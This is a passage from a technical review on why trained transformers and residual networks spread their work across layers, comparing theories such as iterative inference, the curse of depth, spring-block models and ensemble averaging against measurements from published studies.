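Measurements of nearly the same model have given three quite different profiles. He and Su found that log PR falls almost linearly across the layers of Llama 3 8B on the most favourable text. In its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues found that updates shrink sharply near the middle of the stack, and Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other through most of the first two-thirds. GPT-2 XL and the Phi models fit He and Su's line about as well as Llama 3 does, although neighbouring layers in the GPT-2 and Phi families don't correct each other. PR can evidently decline evenly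 in models whose layers divide the work very differently.

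## Why might training spread the work across layers?

Training evaluates only the last layer's prediction, yet predictions in many models improve gradually with depth. Explanations draw on the calculus of residual networks, penalties on large weights, networks simple enough to analyse exactly, and an analogy with springs. Other researchers argue that the usual transformer design should leave the deep layers with little to do.

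### Iterative inference

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, start from the fact that each layer of a residual network adds a vector to the state. Let $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ be the loss that would result if the model's final classifier read the state after layer $l$ directly. For a language model, this is essentially the logit lens's loss. If the next layer's update is small, it changes this loss by about

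$$\mathcal{L}(h_{l+1}) - \mathcal{L}(h_l) \approx F_l(h_l) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An update lowers the loss if its dot product with the gradient is negative, which means that it points at least partly the other way. Adding up these changes from layer $i$ to the end gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{l=i}^{L-1} F_l(h_l) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}$$

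Training lowers the left side, so it tends to make the sum on the right negative. Each layer then acts like a small step of gradient descent on the hidden state instead of the weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues call this iterative inference.

The approximation is accurate only for small updates. Suppose the state is a single number, $h = 2$, and the loss is $h^2/2$, so the gradient is 2. An update of −0.1 should lower the loss by 0.2 and actually lowers it by 0.195. An update of −5 should lower the loss by 10, but it takes $h$ to −3 and raises the loss from 2 to 4.5.

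The derivation also constrains only the sum of the layers' changes to the loss. A total fall of 3 bits could come from three layers that each lower the loss by 1 bit, from one layer that lowers it by 3, or from one layer that raises it by 2 and another that lowers it by 5. Iterative inference therefore gives a reason to expect layers to improve the prediction, but not to expect them to contribute equally.

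Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the idea on four residual networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The average cosine between a block's update and the gradient was negative at every block, most strongly in the higher blocks. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing them ruined the accuracy. The higher blocks made small changes and often corrected predictions that had been wrong by a narrow margin. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build new features and later ones refine them.

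If the later blocks all performed the same refinement, a network could reuse a single block. When Jastrzębski and colleagues shared blocks in this way, the networks performed badly because their states grew out of control and they overfitted. Known techniques partly fixed this, so the failure may reflect difficulties in training as much as real differences between the refinements.

The same derivation applies to transformers, and Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine test on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, so the update was within about 3 degrees of perpendicular to the gradient, and at most 0.25% of its squared length lay along the gradient. Nearly everything a layer writes therefore does something other than lower the loss directly.

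A cosine of 0.05 is still far from chance for vectors this long. Belrose and colleagues treated the states at 2,048 positions as one vector with about 8.4 million entries. Only 5% of pairs of random vectors of that length had a cosine below −0.0006, while almost all the measured cosines were below that threshold.

Random vectors are a weak baseline, though. A few outlier dimensions dominate many hidden states, so two unrelated vectors from the same model can have a much larger cosine than two random ones. The steady negative sign might also come from a correction that a layer adds on every text, such as raising the scores of common words. Pairing each update with the gradient from a different text would show how much of the alignment depends on the text.

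### Weight decay

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist argues that weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, encourages a model to change its input "a little, then a little more" because many small weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Two toy problems with three layers show what we can and can't predict from this argument.

| Task for the three layers | Even split and its cost | Uneven split and its cost |
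|---|---|---|
| Multiply a signal by 8 in total | 2 · 2 · 2 costs 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 8 · 1 · 1 costs 64 + 1 + 1 = 66 |
| Add 6 to a signal in total | 2 + 2 + 2 costs 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 6 + 0 + 0 costs 36 |

Equal weights minimise the weight penalty whether their product or their sum is fixed. A residual network resembles the sum more than the product, because each layer adds its output to the stream. In a pre-LN model, each layer also reads a normalised copy of the state, so doubling the state's length doesn't double what the layer adds. The argument therefore predicts that the layers make changes of similar size, but not that any error falls by a constant factor. Equal additions to a token's logit would multiply its odds by the same factor at every layer, but they wouldn't generally multiply its loss or PR by a constant factor.

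Even the prediction of gradual change depends on how a layer produces its output, a factor missing from the post. An MLP multiplies by two matrices. In the simplest case, where each matrix is a single weight, a layer can add 6 by using two weights of $\sqrt{6}$, which gives a squared-weight penalty of 6 + 6 = 12. Three layers that each add 2 need two weights of $\sqrt{2}$ each, and their total penalty is also 12, so spreading the work doesn't reduce the penalty when each layer has two weights.

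A model may also be able to produce large outputs without large weight matrices. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that transformers do this through $\gamma$, the learned scale in the normalisation at the input of each block, because regularisation keeps the matrices small.

nostalgebraist offers the argument without an experiment, and doubts that it is enough. Under the logit lens, the input token gave way to output-like guesses after one layer of GPT-2, which is hard to square with a preference for changing the input bit by bit. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with different amounts of weight decay and compare how their predictions develop.

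### Deep linear networks

In networks without any nonlinear functions, a constant factor can be proved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, study networks that only multiply their input by one matrix after another:

$$f(x) = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1 x$$

A single matrix could replace the layers, but training still determines how they split the work. This is the fixed-product problem with matrices and no residual stream.

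The task is to sort examples into classes. Wang and colleagues divide the variance within classes by the variance between them, which gives a simplified form of He and Su's separation fuzziness. Call this ratio $C_l$ after $l$ layers. With $n$ examples in each class, their theorem states that

$$\frac{C_{l+1}}{C_l} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}}$$

Strictly, the theorem gives upper and lower bounds close to this value. The number $\varepsilon$ is the factor by which each layer shrinks differences that don't help distinguish the classes.

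The other part of the formula comes from the useful differences. If the $n$ examples of a class are at right angles to one another and have length 1, their average has length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The network must turn this average into a label vector of length 1, which means stretching it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ in total. If every layer stretches it by the same factor, that factor is $n^{1/(2L)}$. Because $C_l$ compares variances, dividing $\varepsilon$ by this factor and squaring the result gives the ratio above.

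With 64 examples per class, six layers and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, the ratio is 0.09/2, or 0.045. Each layer would remove about 95% of the remaining $C_l$, whereas each layer in GPT-1 removes about 0.7% of PR.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and the examples are nearly at right angles to one another.
- The network fits every label exactly, using the smallest overall matrix that can do so.
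- The weights are balanced, so neighbouring layers stretch the useful directions by matching amounts.
- Almost all the other directions shrink by nearly the same factor, $\varepsilon$, at every layer before the last.

The last two assumptions nearly imply the conclusion, because equal stretching and equal shrinking give an equal ratio. The argument therefore depends largely on whether training produces weights that meet these assumptions. Wang and colleagues prove that it does in a narrow case, where the data are exactly orthogonal, there are as many examples as dimensions, and training takes infinitesimally small steps that end at a global optimum. Each hidden layer must also start as an orthogonal matrix with the same scale.

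In that case, $\varepsilon$ is the starting scale, since training never changes those directions. The constant factor therefore depends partly on a number the researcher chose before training. Unequal starting scales would presumably lead to unequal factors.

The pattern also held approximately outside the proven case, in linear layers trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ordinary starting weights. Wang and colleagues also compared an eight-layer nonlinear network with one in which only the first three layers were nonlinear. The later layers of both networks compressed the classes in similar ways, which supports using linear networks to model deep layers once the early layers have made the classes separable.

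They also measured the angle between the averages of the two most similar classes. The theorem's lower bound on this angle rises by an equal amount at each layer, not by an equal factor. So even in a network that fits the theory, the apparent pattern of progress depends on the measure.

The theorem plausibly explains He and Su's result for image classifiers, but its assumptions don't fit language modelling. A model's hidden state has thousands of numbers, while the training text has billions or trillions of tokens. Different tokens can also follow the same context, so no network can fit every label exactly.

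### The spring-block theory

Even among image classifiers, equal separation is far from universal. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, call the law "brittle" and point out that many networks don't follow it. They explain this by comparing a network to a row of blocks joined by springs, with one end fixed and the other pulled towards a target.

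| Spring chain | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Extension of one spring | Fall in the logarithm of the within-class to between-class ratio at one layer |
| Pull on the far end | Pressure from the training loss |
| Friction under the blocks | Nonlinearity |
| Random shaking | Randomness in training, for example from dropout or small batches |

A block moves when the spring ahead of it pulls harder than the spring behind. Without friction or shaking, the blocks come to rest only when every spring has the same extension. Each extension represents a change in a logarithm, so equal extensions mean that the underlying quantity changes by equal factors.

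With friction, a block can stop while the pulls on it are still unequal. Let $k$ be the stiffness of the springs and $\mu_\rightarrow$ the friction against movement towards the pull. Each spring then ends up longer than the one before it by

$$d_{l+1} - d_l = \frac{\mu_\rightarrow}{k}$$

Deep layers therefore do more of the work. Shaking frees the blocks, much as jiggling a stiff folding ruler helps all its sections open. But it can also move blocks backwards, against a separate friction $\mu_\leftarrow$. With strong shaking, the difference becomes

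$$d_{l+1} - d_l \approx \frac{\mu_\rightarrow - \mu_\leftarrow}{2k}$$

If backward friction is greater than forward friction, this difference is negative. The blocks slip forward more easily than back, so the springs near the fixed end stretch most, which means that shallow layers contribute more.

For example, take eight springs with an average extension of 1, a stiffness of 1, forward friction of 0.1 and backward friction of 0.2. Without shaking, the extensions rise evenly from 0.65 to 1.35. With very strong shaking, they fall from about 1.18 to 0.83. At some level of shaking in between, all eight extensions are equal.

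Shi and colleagues justify the unequal friction by noting that noise builds up as a signal passes through a network, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest gradients. They tested the predictions on handwritten digits from MNIST by varying the networks' nonlinearity and four sources of noise: corrupted data and labels, learning rate, dropout and batch size. For all four sources, the deep layers did most of the separation when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, and weakening the nonlinearity and adding noise shifted the separation to the shallow layers.

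They also changed the noise while training a single convolutional network. At first, most of the contribution came from its deep layers. Adding 5% dropout made the layers' contributions nearly equal and raised test accuracy. Raising dropout to 30% shifted the contribution to the shallow layers and lowered accuracy.

This is good evidence that noise affects how layers share the work, but weaker evidence that sharing it equally improves the network. Moderate noise often reduces overfitting by itself, so accuracy could peak at about the same noise level for a different reason. The gain can also be small. In one set of single runs, test accuracy was 92.52% when the layers shared the work most evenly and 91.93% when the deep layers did more. In CIFAR-10 experiments with different learning rates, the deep layers did slightly more of the work in the best networks.

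The spring equations aren't derived from those of neural network training. Shi and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning that it reproduces the overall behaviour without deriving it from individual neurons. They defend this approach by pointing to other sciences, such as seismology, which models earthquakes with a similar chain of springs and blocks. The lack of a derivation matters because the two friction values don't correspond to anything directly measurable in a network, and they could be chosen to fit any of the three shapes. The prediction about adding noise is more useful because an experiment could contradict it.

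The experiments mostly use image classifiers. One could test the theory on language by training the same small transformer with several dropout rates and checking whether the line of log PR bends in the predicted direction.

### The curse of depth

In pre-LN transformers, normalisation may work against an equal division. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, use the name for their claim that deep layers contribute much less than early ones. For an attention part or MLP $f$ with input $x$, the output is $y = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, and its derivative is

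$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\, \mathrm{LN}(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the state's entries, so its derivative shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ keeps growing with depth, the second term shrinks and the whole derivative approaches $I$.

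*Mix-LN* (2024) had already made this argument and compared pre-LN with post-LN models. In post-LN, the $1/\sigma$ factors multiply together during backpropagation, so the gradients of early layers vanish. Post-LN should therefore weaken the early layers, while pre-LN should weaken the deep ones.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* uses a simple calculation to show why $\sigma$ grows. If $L$ layers add independent random vectors of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. Each new vector is therefore a smaller fraction of the sum. Later layers in trained models counteract this by writing longer vectors, but this makes the stream longer still. If every new vector were as long as the sum so far and at right angles to it, the squared length would double at each layer.

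Sun and colleagues prove that the variance $\sigma^2$ grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, assuming that states and weights are independent and normally distributed. Their strongest conclusion, that the gradient through an infinitely deep stack is bounded, requires exponential growth. But in their formula, each layer multiplies the variance by about $1 + 1/\sigma$. If that formula holds, $\sigma$ rises by roughly half a unit per layer, so the variance grows with the square of the depth. The proof therefore shows how deep layers could come to have less effect, but doesn't establish that this must happen.

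A layer whose derivative is close to the identity can also still affect the prediction. As in the toy model for the Jacobian lens, a layer that adds the same vector to every state can change the top prediction, even though its derivative is exactly the identity. Iterative inference depends on small updates, so small updates alone are not a sign of failure.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Sun and colleagues trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. In the pre-LN model, removing a single layer barely affected accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for most layers after the first. In the post-LN model, removing a deep layer reduced accuracy most, and removing an early one made little difference. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the link with depth in a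 separate comparison of pre-LN models that differed only in their number of layers, from 12 to 32. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less effective and more redundant.

Sun and colleagues propose a fix called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of each normalisation by $1/\sqrt{l}$, where $l$ is the layer number. It adds no trainable weights. The table shows perplexity in their Llama-style models.

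| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary pre-LN | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the final training loss was 2.50 instead of 2.69. In the smallest model, the variance at the last layer stayed near 25 instead of reaching about 175, and the damage from removing single layers was more even across layers.

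Lower variance may not be the main reason for the gain. Another method, scaled initialisation, starts some weights at smaller values. It left the smallest model's variance about as high as before, but achieved about 70% of LayerNorm Scaling's improvement in perplexity, reducing it to 26.04. It is also not obvious that LayerNorm Scaling should strengthen deep layers, because it shrinks their inputs the most. They gain influence only if the stream they add to shrinks even more.

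*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), however, found that LayerNorm Scaling was no better than the ordinary design on three measures of how much a model uses its depth, and that it seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their depth more.

LayerNorm Scaling also works poorly in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival design, compared several kinds of normalisation in models with up to 512 layers. With LayerNorm Scaling, the loss got worse beyond 96 layers, even when the learning rate was tuned separately at every depth. Ordinary pre-LN kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. Deep pre-LN layers may be inefficient, but in this comparison adding them still helped well beyond the depth of most current models.

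### Which explanations have faced language models?

Only iterative inference and the curse of depth have been tested directly on language models, and neither predicts an equal factor across layers. The main evidence for iterative inference is the sign of the cosine in one model, Pythia 6.9B. The evidence for the curse of depth covers many more models and includes changes to the architecture, but researchers disagree about whether the proposed fix works for the reason its inventors give.

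The deep-linear theorem and the spring-block theory can both predict equal factors, but the evidence for them comes from classifiers, and no one seems to have tested either on a language model. The weight-decay argument also lacks a test. Liu and colleagues studied language models and proposed that similar layers average out one another's errors, but their evidence comes mainly from how the final loss changes with depth.

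Evidence for the curse of depth doesn't by itself count against He and Su's law. Llama 2 13B follows the law closely, although Sun and colleagues found that its state hardly changes direction over the last third of the layers. A regression can give a large weight to a small part of the state, so PR can keep falling even though the state as a whole barely changes.

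## Does extra depth add new steps or average out errors?

A deeper transformer usually predicts text better than a shallower one of the same width. Its extra layers might carry out steps that the shallower model doesn't perform, or they might do more of the same work and make the result more accurate. Liu and colleagues divide the second possibility in two and test the resulting three hypotheses on language models and on small artificial networks.

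### Three hypotheses

In compositional assembly, each layer builds on the features that earlier layers produced. Early layers might handle grammar, middle layers meaning, and late layers reasoning. A deeper model would add more abstract steps at the end. Simple inputs should then need fewer layers, so their hidden states should stop changing early. Shallow and deep models should also have similar early layers.

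In procedural assembly, the hidden state follows a smooth path from the embedding to the prediction, and each layer moves it one short, straight step along that path. Computers solve differential equations in the same way. A model with twice as many layers takes steps half as long and stays closer to the path.

In ensemble averaging, many layers each make a rough estimate of the same overall change and add a small fraction of that estimate to the residual stream. Their errors partly cancel, and more so with more layers.

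### How far each layer turns the state

Liu and colleagues ran two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m and measured the angle between the hidden states before and after each of its 24 layers. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, and the middle layers turned it much less.

They then grouped the tokens by their 24 angles and found two clusters. One held 99.6% of the tokens, and its angles resembled an ideal pattern in which every middle layer turns the state by about 26 degrees. The angles of the other 0.4% resembled a pattern in which the state stops turning after the first few layers. The tokens they checked in this small cluster were the first tokens of documents, so early stopping seems to reflect a token's position more than the simplicity of the text.

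Across Pythia models of different sizes, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Qwen2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, although the last few OPT layers behaved differently from the rest. Compositional assembly doesn't explain why the middle layers' turns shrink as a model gets deeper, and Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers don't use it.

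Turns of equal size are weaker evidence against composition than they first appear, because a layer that retrieves a fact and a layer that suppresses a wrong answer could both turn the state by 26 degrees. Curth and colleagues did find that some larger models needed fewer layers for shorter family stories, as compositional assembly would predict. They also cite theoretical work in which a transformer's depth limits the reasoning problems it can solve. Extra layers that only averaged many attempts at a two-step deduction wouldn't complete a ten-step one.

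To separate the other two hypotheses, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between one layer's update and the next. On a smooth path, neighbouring updates should point in nearly the same direction. The angles in the language models were large, which suggests there is no smooth path, but the researchers had no reference for how large the angles should be. They looked for a clearer difference between the hypotheses in how quickly the loss falls as models get deeper.

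### Why the two hypotheses predict different losses

Suppose a model has $L$ layers and its final hidden state misses the ideal state by a small distance. The loss is lowest at the ideal state, so its slope there is zero and the extra loss grows with the square of the distance.

Under ensemble averaging, each of the $L$ layers adds $1/L$ of its own estimate, along with $1/L$ of that estimate's error. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, so their sum grows as $\sqrt{L}$. The total error is therefore $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$, and the extra loss, which is proportional to the squared error, is proportional to $1/L$. For example, if each layer's estimate is typically wrong by 1, the average of four layers is typically wrong by 0.5 and the average of 16 by 0.25, so using four times as many layers halves the error and cuts the squared error to a quarter.

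On a smooth path, the error comes from taking straight steps along a curve. A step of length $1/L$ misses the curve by an amount proportional to $1/L^2$. If these errors are independent, their total is proportional to $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L^2 = 1/L^{3/2}$, which gives an extra loss proportional to $1/L^3$.

| How layers work | Error from one layer | Errors from different layers | Total error | Extra loss |
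|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $1/L$ | Independent | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | $1/L$ |
| Averaging | $1/L$ | All in the same direction | Constant | Constant |
| Smooth path | $1/L^2$ | Independent | $1/L^{3/2}$ | $1/L^3$ |
| Smooth path | $1/L^2$ | All in the same direction | $1/L$ | $1/L^2$ |

The assumption that the errors are independent matters in both cases. Straight steps along a steadily bending curve tend to miss it on the same side. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its size reaches 2.718 after one unit of time. Ten straight steps reach 2.594 and 20 reach 2.653, so doubling the steps roughly halves the error and quarters its square, as in the last row.

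Layers in an ensemble may not be independent either, since Patrawala and colleagues found corrections between neighbouring layers. Such limited dependence needn't change the exponent. If only neighbouring layers' errors were correlated, at −0.2, averaging in a deep model would leave about 40% less squared error than if all the errors were independent, but the squared error would still fall as $1/L$. An error that all the layers share is more serious, because averaging can't remove it.

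### The exponent in language models

Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study how loss depends on model size and training data. They split the loss into separate terms for width $m$, depth $L$ and the number of training tokens $D$, plus a minimum $\mathcal{L}_0$ that no model can go below:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathcal{L}_0$$

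The fit used 203 data points and gave a depth exponent $\alpha_L$ of 1.2 ± 0.3. This is close to the value of 1 expected from averaging and six standard errors below the value of 3 expected from a well-trained smooth path. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, and the formula's predictions were off by 0.4% on average. When the researchers left the first and last layers out of the count because they behave differently, the depth exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

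The formula assumes a power law, but a good fit doesn't rule out theories that predict the depth term falls exponentially. The researchers also dropped the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from models early in training. They chose that number based on how precise the fit became, although the exponents stayed similar when they dropped more.

Another check casts some doubt on the stated precision. Refitting 200 random resamples of the same points gave an average depth exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The two estimates of uncertainty should be roughly equal, but they differ by a factor of 15, possibly because the refits stayed close to a shared starting value. The wider range is safer to use.

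Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that the depth exponent is exactly 1 in current language models, whatever the details of the data or design. They fixed the exponent at 1 and refitted the Chinchilla and Pythia losses. The formula matched both, but a fit with a fixed exponent can't show that the exponent is right. They also acknowledge that Pythia's narrow range of sizes makes its evidence on depth less conclusive.

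If they are right, the best ratio of width to depth is the same for any number of parameters. They estimate it at about 64 for Chinchilla, though any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the loss that a better model could remove. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio, about 118, is within that range. When developers also divide computing power optimally between model size and training data, limited depth accounts for one-sixth of the removable loss, so doubling the depth alone would remove about 8% of the total.

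### Networks with a known answer

To test whether the two hypotheses produce different exponents, Liu and colleagues trained small "student" networks to imitate a deeper "teacher". Both had a residual stream of width 32 and an MLP in each layer, but no attention. The teacher had 128 layers and 128 possible outputs, and the students had 6 to 48 layers.

In one version of the teacher, all the layers had the same weights, so the hidden state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, so the hidden state moved in a random walk. A student with fewer layers can't follow a random walk in small steps, because the direction at one point can't be predicted from the direction at the point before. Each student layer has to approximate the teacher's overall transformation instead.

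The students' depth exponent stayed close to 1 with the random teacher. With the smooth teacher, it ranged from 1 to 3, depending on how concentrated the teacher's output probabilities were. When the probabilities were spread out, the exponent rose from near 1 early in training to near 3 by the end. When they were sharply peaked, the students learned much more slowly and the exponent stayed close to 1.

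Next-token distributions are often sharply peaked, so a language model could follow a smooth path and still have an exponent near 1 because its training is unfinished. This weakens the argument from the exponent. Liu and colleagues reply that they are interested in the loss that remains after training converges. But the Chinchilla formula has no term for an interaction between depth and training, so error from unfinished training could be included in the depth term.

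The angles between neighbouring updates don't settle the question either. They were smaller in students of the smooth teacher than in students of the random teacher, as expected, but the smooth teacher's students still made updates that were far from parallel. A language model with large angles could therefore still be following a smooth path that it learned imperfectly.

In a more useful test, the researchers put two MLPs in each of the students' layers. The first estimated the state halfway through the step, and the second used that estimate to choose the full step. This standard technique follows curves more accurately, but it shouldn't reduce independent errors any faster. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher and stayed near 1 with the random one. Training language models of several depths with such layers would help distinguish the hypotheses, but the researchers ran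 this test only on the small networks.

They consider ensemble averaging the most likely explanation for language models because it fits both the exponent and the update angles. They don't claim to have ruled out other mechanisms that could produce the same measurements.

### Groups of layers

Layers can average out errors even if they have different functions. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups, each with its own function, and that a deeper model has larger groups instead of more functions. Extra depth would then make a fixed series of steps more accurate.

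For example, Pythia-12B completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" made the model fail. Restoring a single hidden state at one of the landmark's tokens helped in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the one at "downtown" helped in a later group. Earlier research found similar groups in three other models, and their lengths grew roughly in proportion to model depth.

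The recovery varied irregularly from layer to layer within each group, which they interpret as a sign of noisy, redundant work. The evidence is thin because it comes from one sentence. The five smaller Pythia models they tried gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise. A restored state also contains everything that earlier layers added, so recovery at ten successive layers doesn't show that all ten retrieve the fact.

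### Why layers might make similar estimates

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* that the earlier work didn't explain why layers would behave alike. They propose that the cause is the softmax in attention, which lets each layer concentrate on the few tokens that matter.

One test of this used a simplified transformer on an artificial task. The model sees many examples, each with a numerical label, and has to find the two most similar to a new example and average their labels. Without softmax, the error stopped falling after one or two layers. With softmax, it kept falling roughly as $1/L$ towards a minimum for every type of data tested.

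Their formula for the squared error separates what averaging can and can't remove:

$$R_L = C_L + \frac{A_L - C_L}{L}$$

$A_L$ is the average squared error of the individual layers, and $C_L$ is the average product of two different layers' errors. If two layers have errors of 3 and 1, $A_L$ is 5 and $C_L$ is 3, so $R_L$ is 3 + 2/2 = 4, the square of their average error, 2. Adding layers shrinks the part of $R_L$ that comes from disagreement between layers but does not remove the shared part, $C_L$.

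The formula is exact, but it gives a $1/L$ decline only if $A_L$ and $C_L$ settle at constant values as depth grows, as they did in the experiments. The model's design also favours this result, because every layer reads the same unchanged examples and the model divides each layer's output by $L$, which makes its prediction an average. Peng and colleagues saw a similar trend when they made the design more like a standard transformer, for example by letting each layer process earlier layers' output. They acknowledge that full language models may not use this mechanism.

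If many layers mainly average out errors, giving each one its own weights may be wasteful. A looped model, which passes the hidden state through the same block of layers several times, might keep much of the benefit with fewer parameters.

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured how much of the benefit remains. They trained 116 models in which each token passed through 20 layers, but some models repeated a shared block two, four or eight times. Repeating a block $r$ times was equivalent to about $r^{0.46}$ blocks with separate weights, so four passes were equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. With equal training compute, the models with repeated blocks always had a higher loss than those without, and the gap grew with the number of repeats.

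Separate layers therefore contribute something that repeated layers don't. They may perform different steps, which would count against averaging. But averaging could also explain the result, because it works best when layers make different errors, and layers with identical weights may tend to repeat the same ones. Separate weights can also store more facts. The result limits how much a model can save by sharing layers, but it doesn't show which of these reasons is responsible.

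### Can both laws of depth be true?

He and Su's law can hold alongside inverse depth scaling because the decay ratio $\rho$ is closer to 1 in larger models.

Suppose that $\rho = 1 - c/L$, where $c$ is a constant and $L$ is now the number of steps. The share of the error that remains after the whole stack is

$$\rho^L = \left(1 - \frac{c}{L}\right)^L \to e^{-c}$$

as $L$ grows. Each model's error falls geometrically, but a deeper model only divides the same total reduction into smaller steps. For the remaining share to fall with depth, $c$ has to grow. If it grows roughly as the natural logarithm of $L$, the remaining share is about $1/L$. The table compares a constant $c$ of 2 with a factor of exactly $L^{-1/L}$, which leaves $1/L$.

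| Steps | Factor per step, constant $c$ | Share left | Factor per step, inverse scaling | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.833 | 11.2% | 0.813 | 8.3% |
| 24 | 0.917 | 12.4% | 0.876 | 4.2% |
| 48 | 0.958 | 13.0% | 0.923 | 2.1% |
| 96 | 0.979 | 13.3% | 0.954 | 1.0% |

In both cases, the factor is the same at every step within a model and closer to 1 in deeper models, so an exponential fall within each model is compatible with a power law across models. He and Su found that a smaller share of PR remains in larger models, so $c$ must grow with size in their data, but they didn't test whether it grows logarithmically.

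However, the calculation doesn't derive one law from the other. PR is a different quantity from the loss, and in GPT-1 PR falls by only about 7% across all the layers, which corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.08.

Averaging alone wouldn't usually shrink the unexplained share by the same factor at every layer of a model. Suppose each layer adds the same signal to the state, plus independent noise with $v$ times the signal's variance. A regression to recover the signal after $l$ layers then leaves a share $v/(v+l)$ unexplained. If $v$ is 1, the share is 1/2 after the first layer, then 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so the factors are 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. But if $v$ is 137, each layer multiplies the share by about 0.993, and after 12 layers it is 92.6% of its value after the first, which matches GPT-1's figures.

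Very noisy layers could therefore produce something close to He and Su's law. In that example, however, doubling the depth from 12 layers to 24 would lower the final share only from 0.92 to 0.85, whereas inverse scaling predicts it would halve. The match with GPT-1 also only weakly supports averaging, because almost any slow and steady process would fit such a small decline.

Looped models provide a closer parallel, measured in the loss itself. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained models with 140 million and 370 million parameters to use an average of $\mu$ loops, from 2 to 12, and then ran them with up to 24. The loss after $T$ loops followed

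$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \mathcal{L}_\infty + Z e^{-zT/\mu}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is the model's lowest achievable loss, and $Z$ and $z$ are fitted constants. Each loop multiplies the distance from $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ by $e^{-z/\mu}$, or roughly $1 - z/\mu$ when $\mu$ is large, which has the same form as $1 - c/L$. A model trained with more loops therefore makes less progress in each one. Its $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is lower, though, and follows a power law across models.

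This shows that the two kinds of law can occur together in real language models, but ordinary transformers may work differently. Prairie and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, so their models, unlike ordinary transformers, learned to make predictions at different depths.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also shows this dependence on training depth. Loss fell with each loop, but at the same loop it could differ considerably between models with different maximum numbers of loops.

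Running a trained model for more loops isn't equivalent to training a deeper one. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), the looped model Huginn solved 26.7% of the GSM8K maths problems with 8 loops, 38.2% with 16, 39.1% with 32 and 39.7% with 64. If each doubling had halved the distance to a ceiling, the gain of 11.5 percentage points from 8 to 16 loops would have been followed by gains of about 5.8 and 2.9, but the actual gains were 0.9 and 0.6. Prairie and colleagues saw a similar plateau in the loss, near the number of loops used in training.
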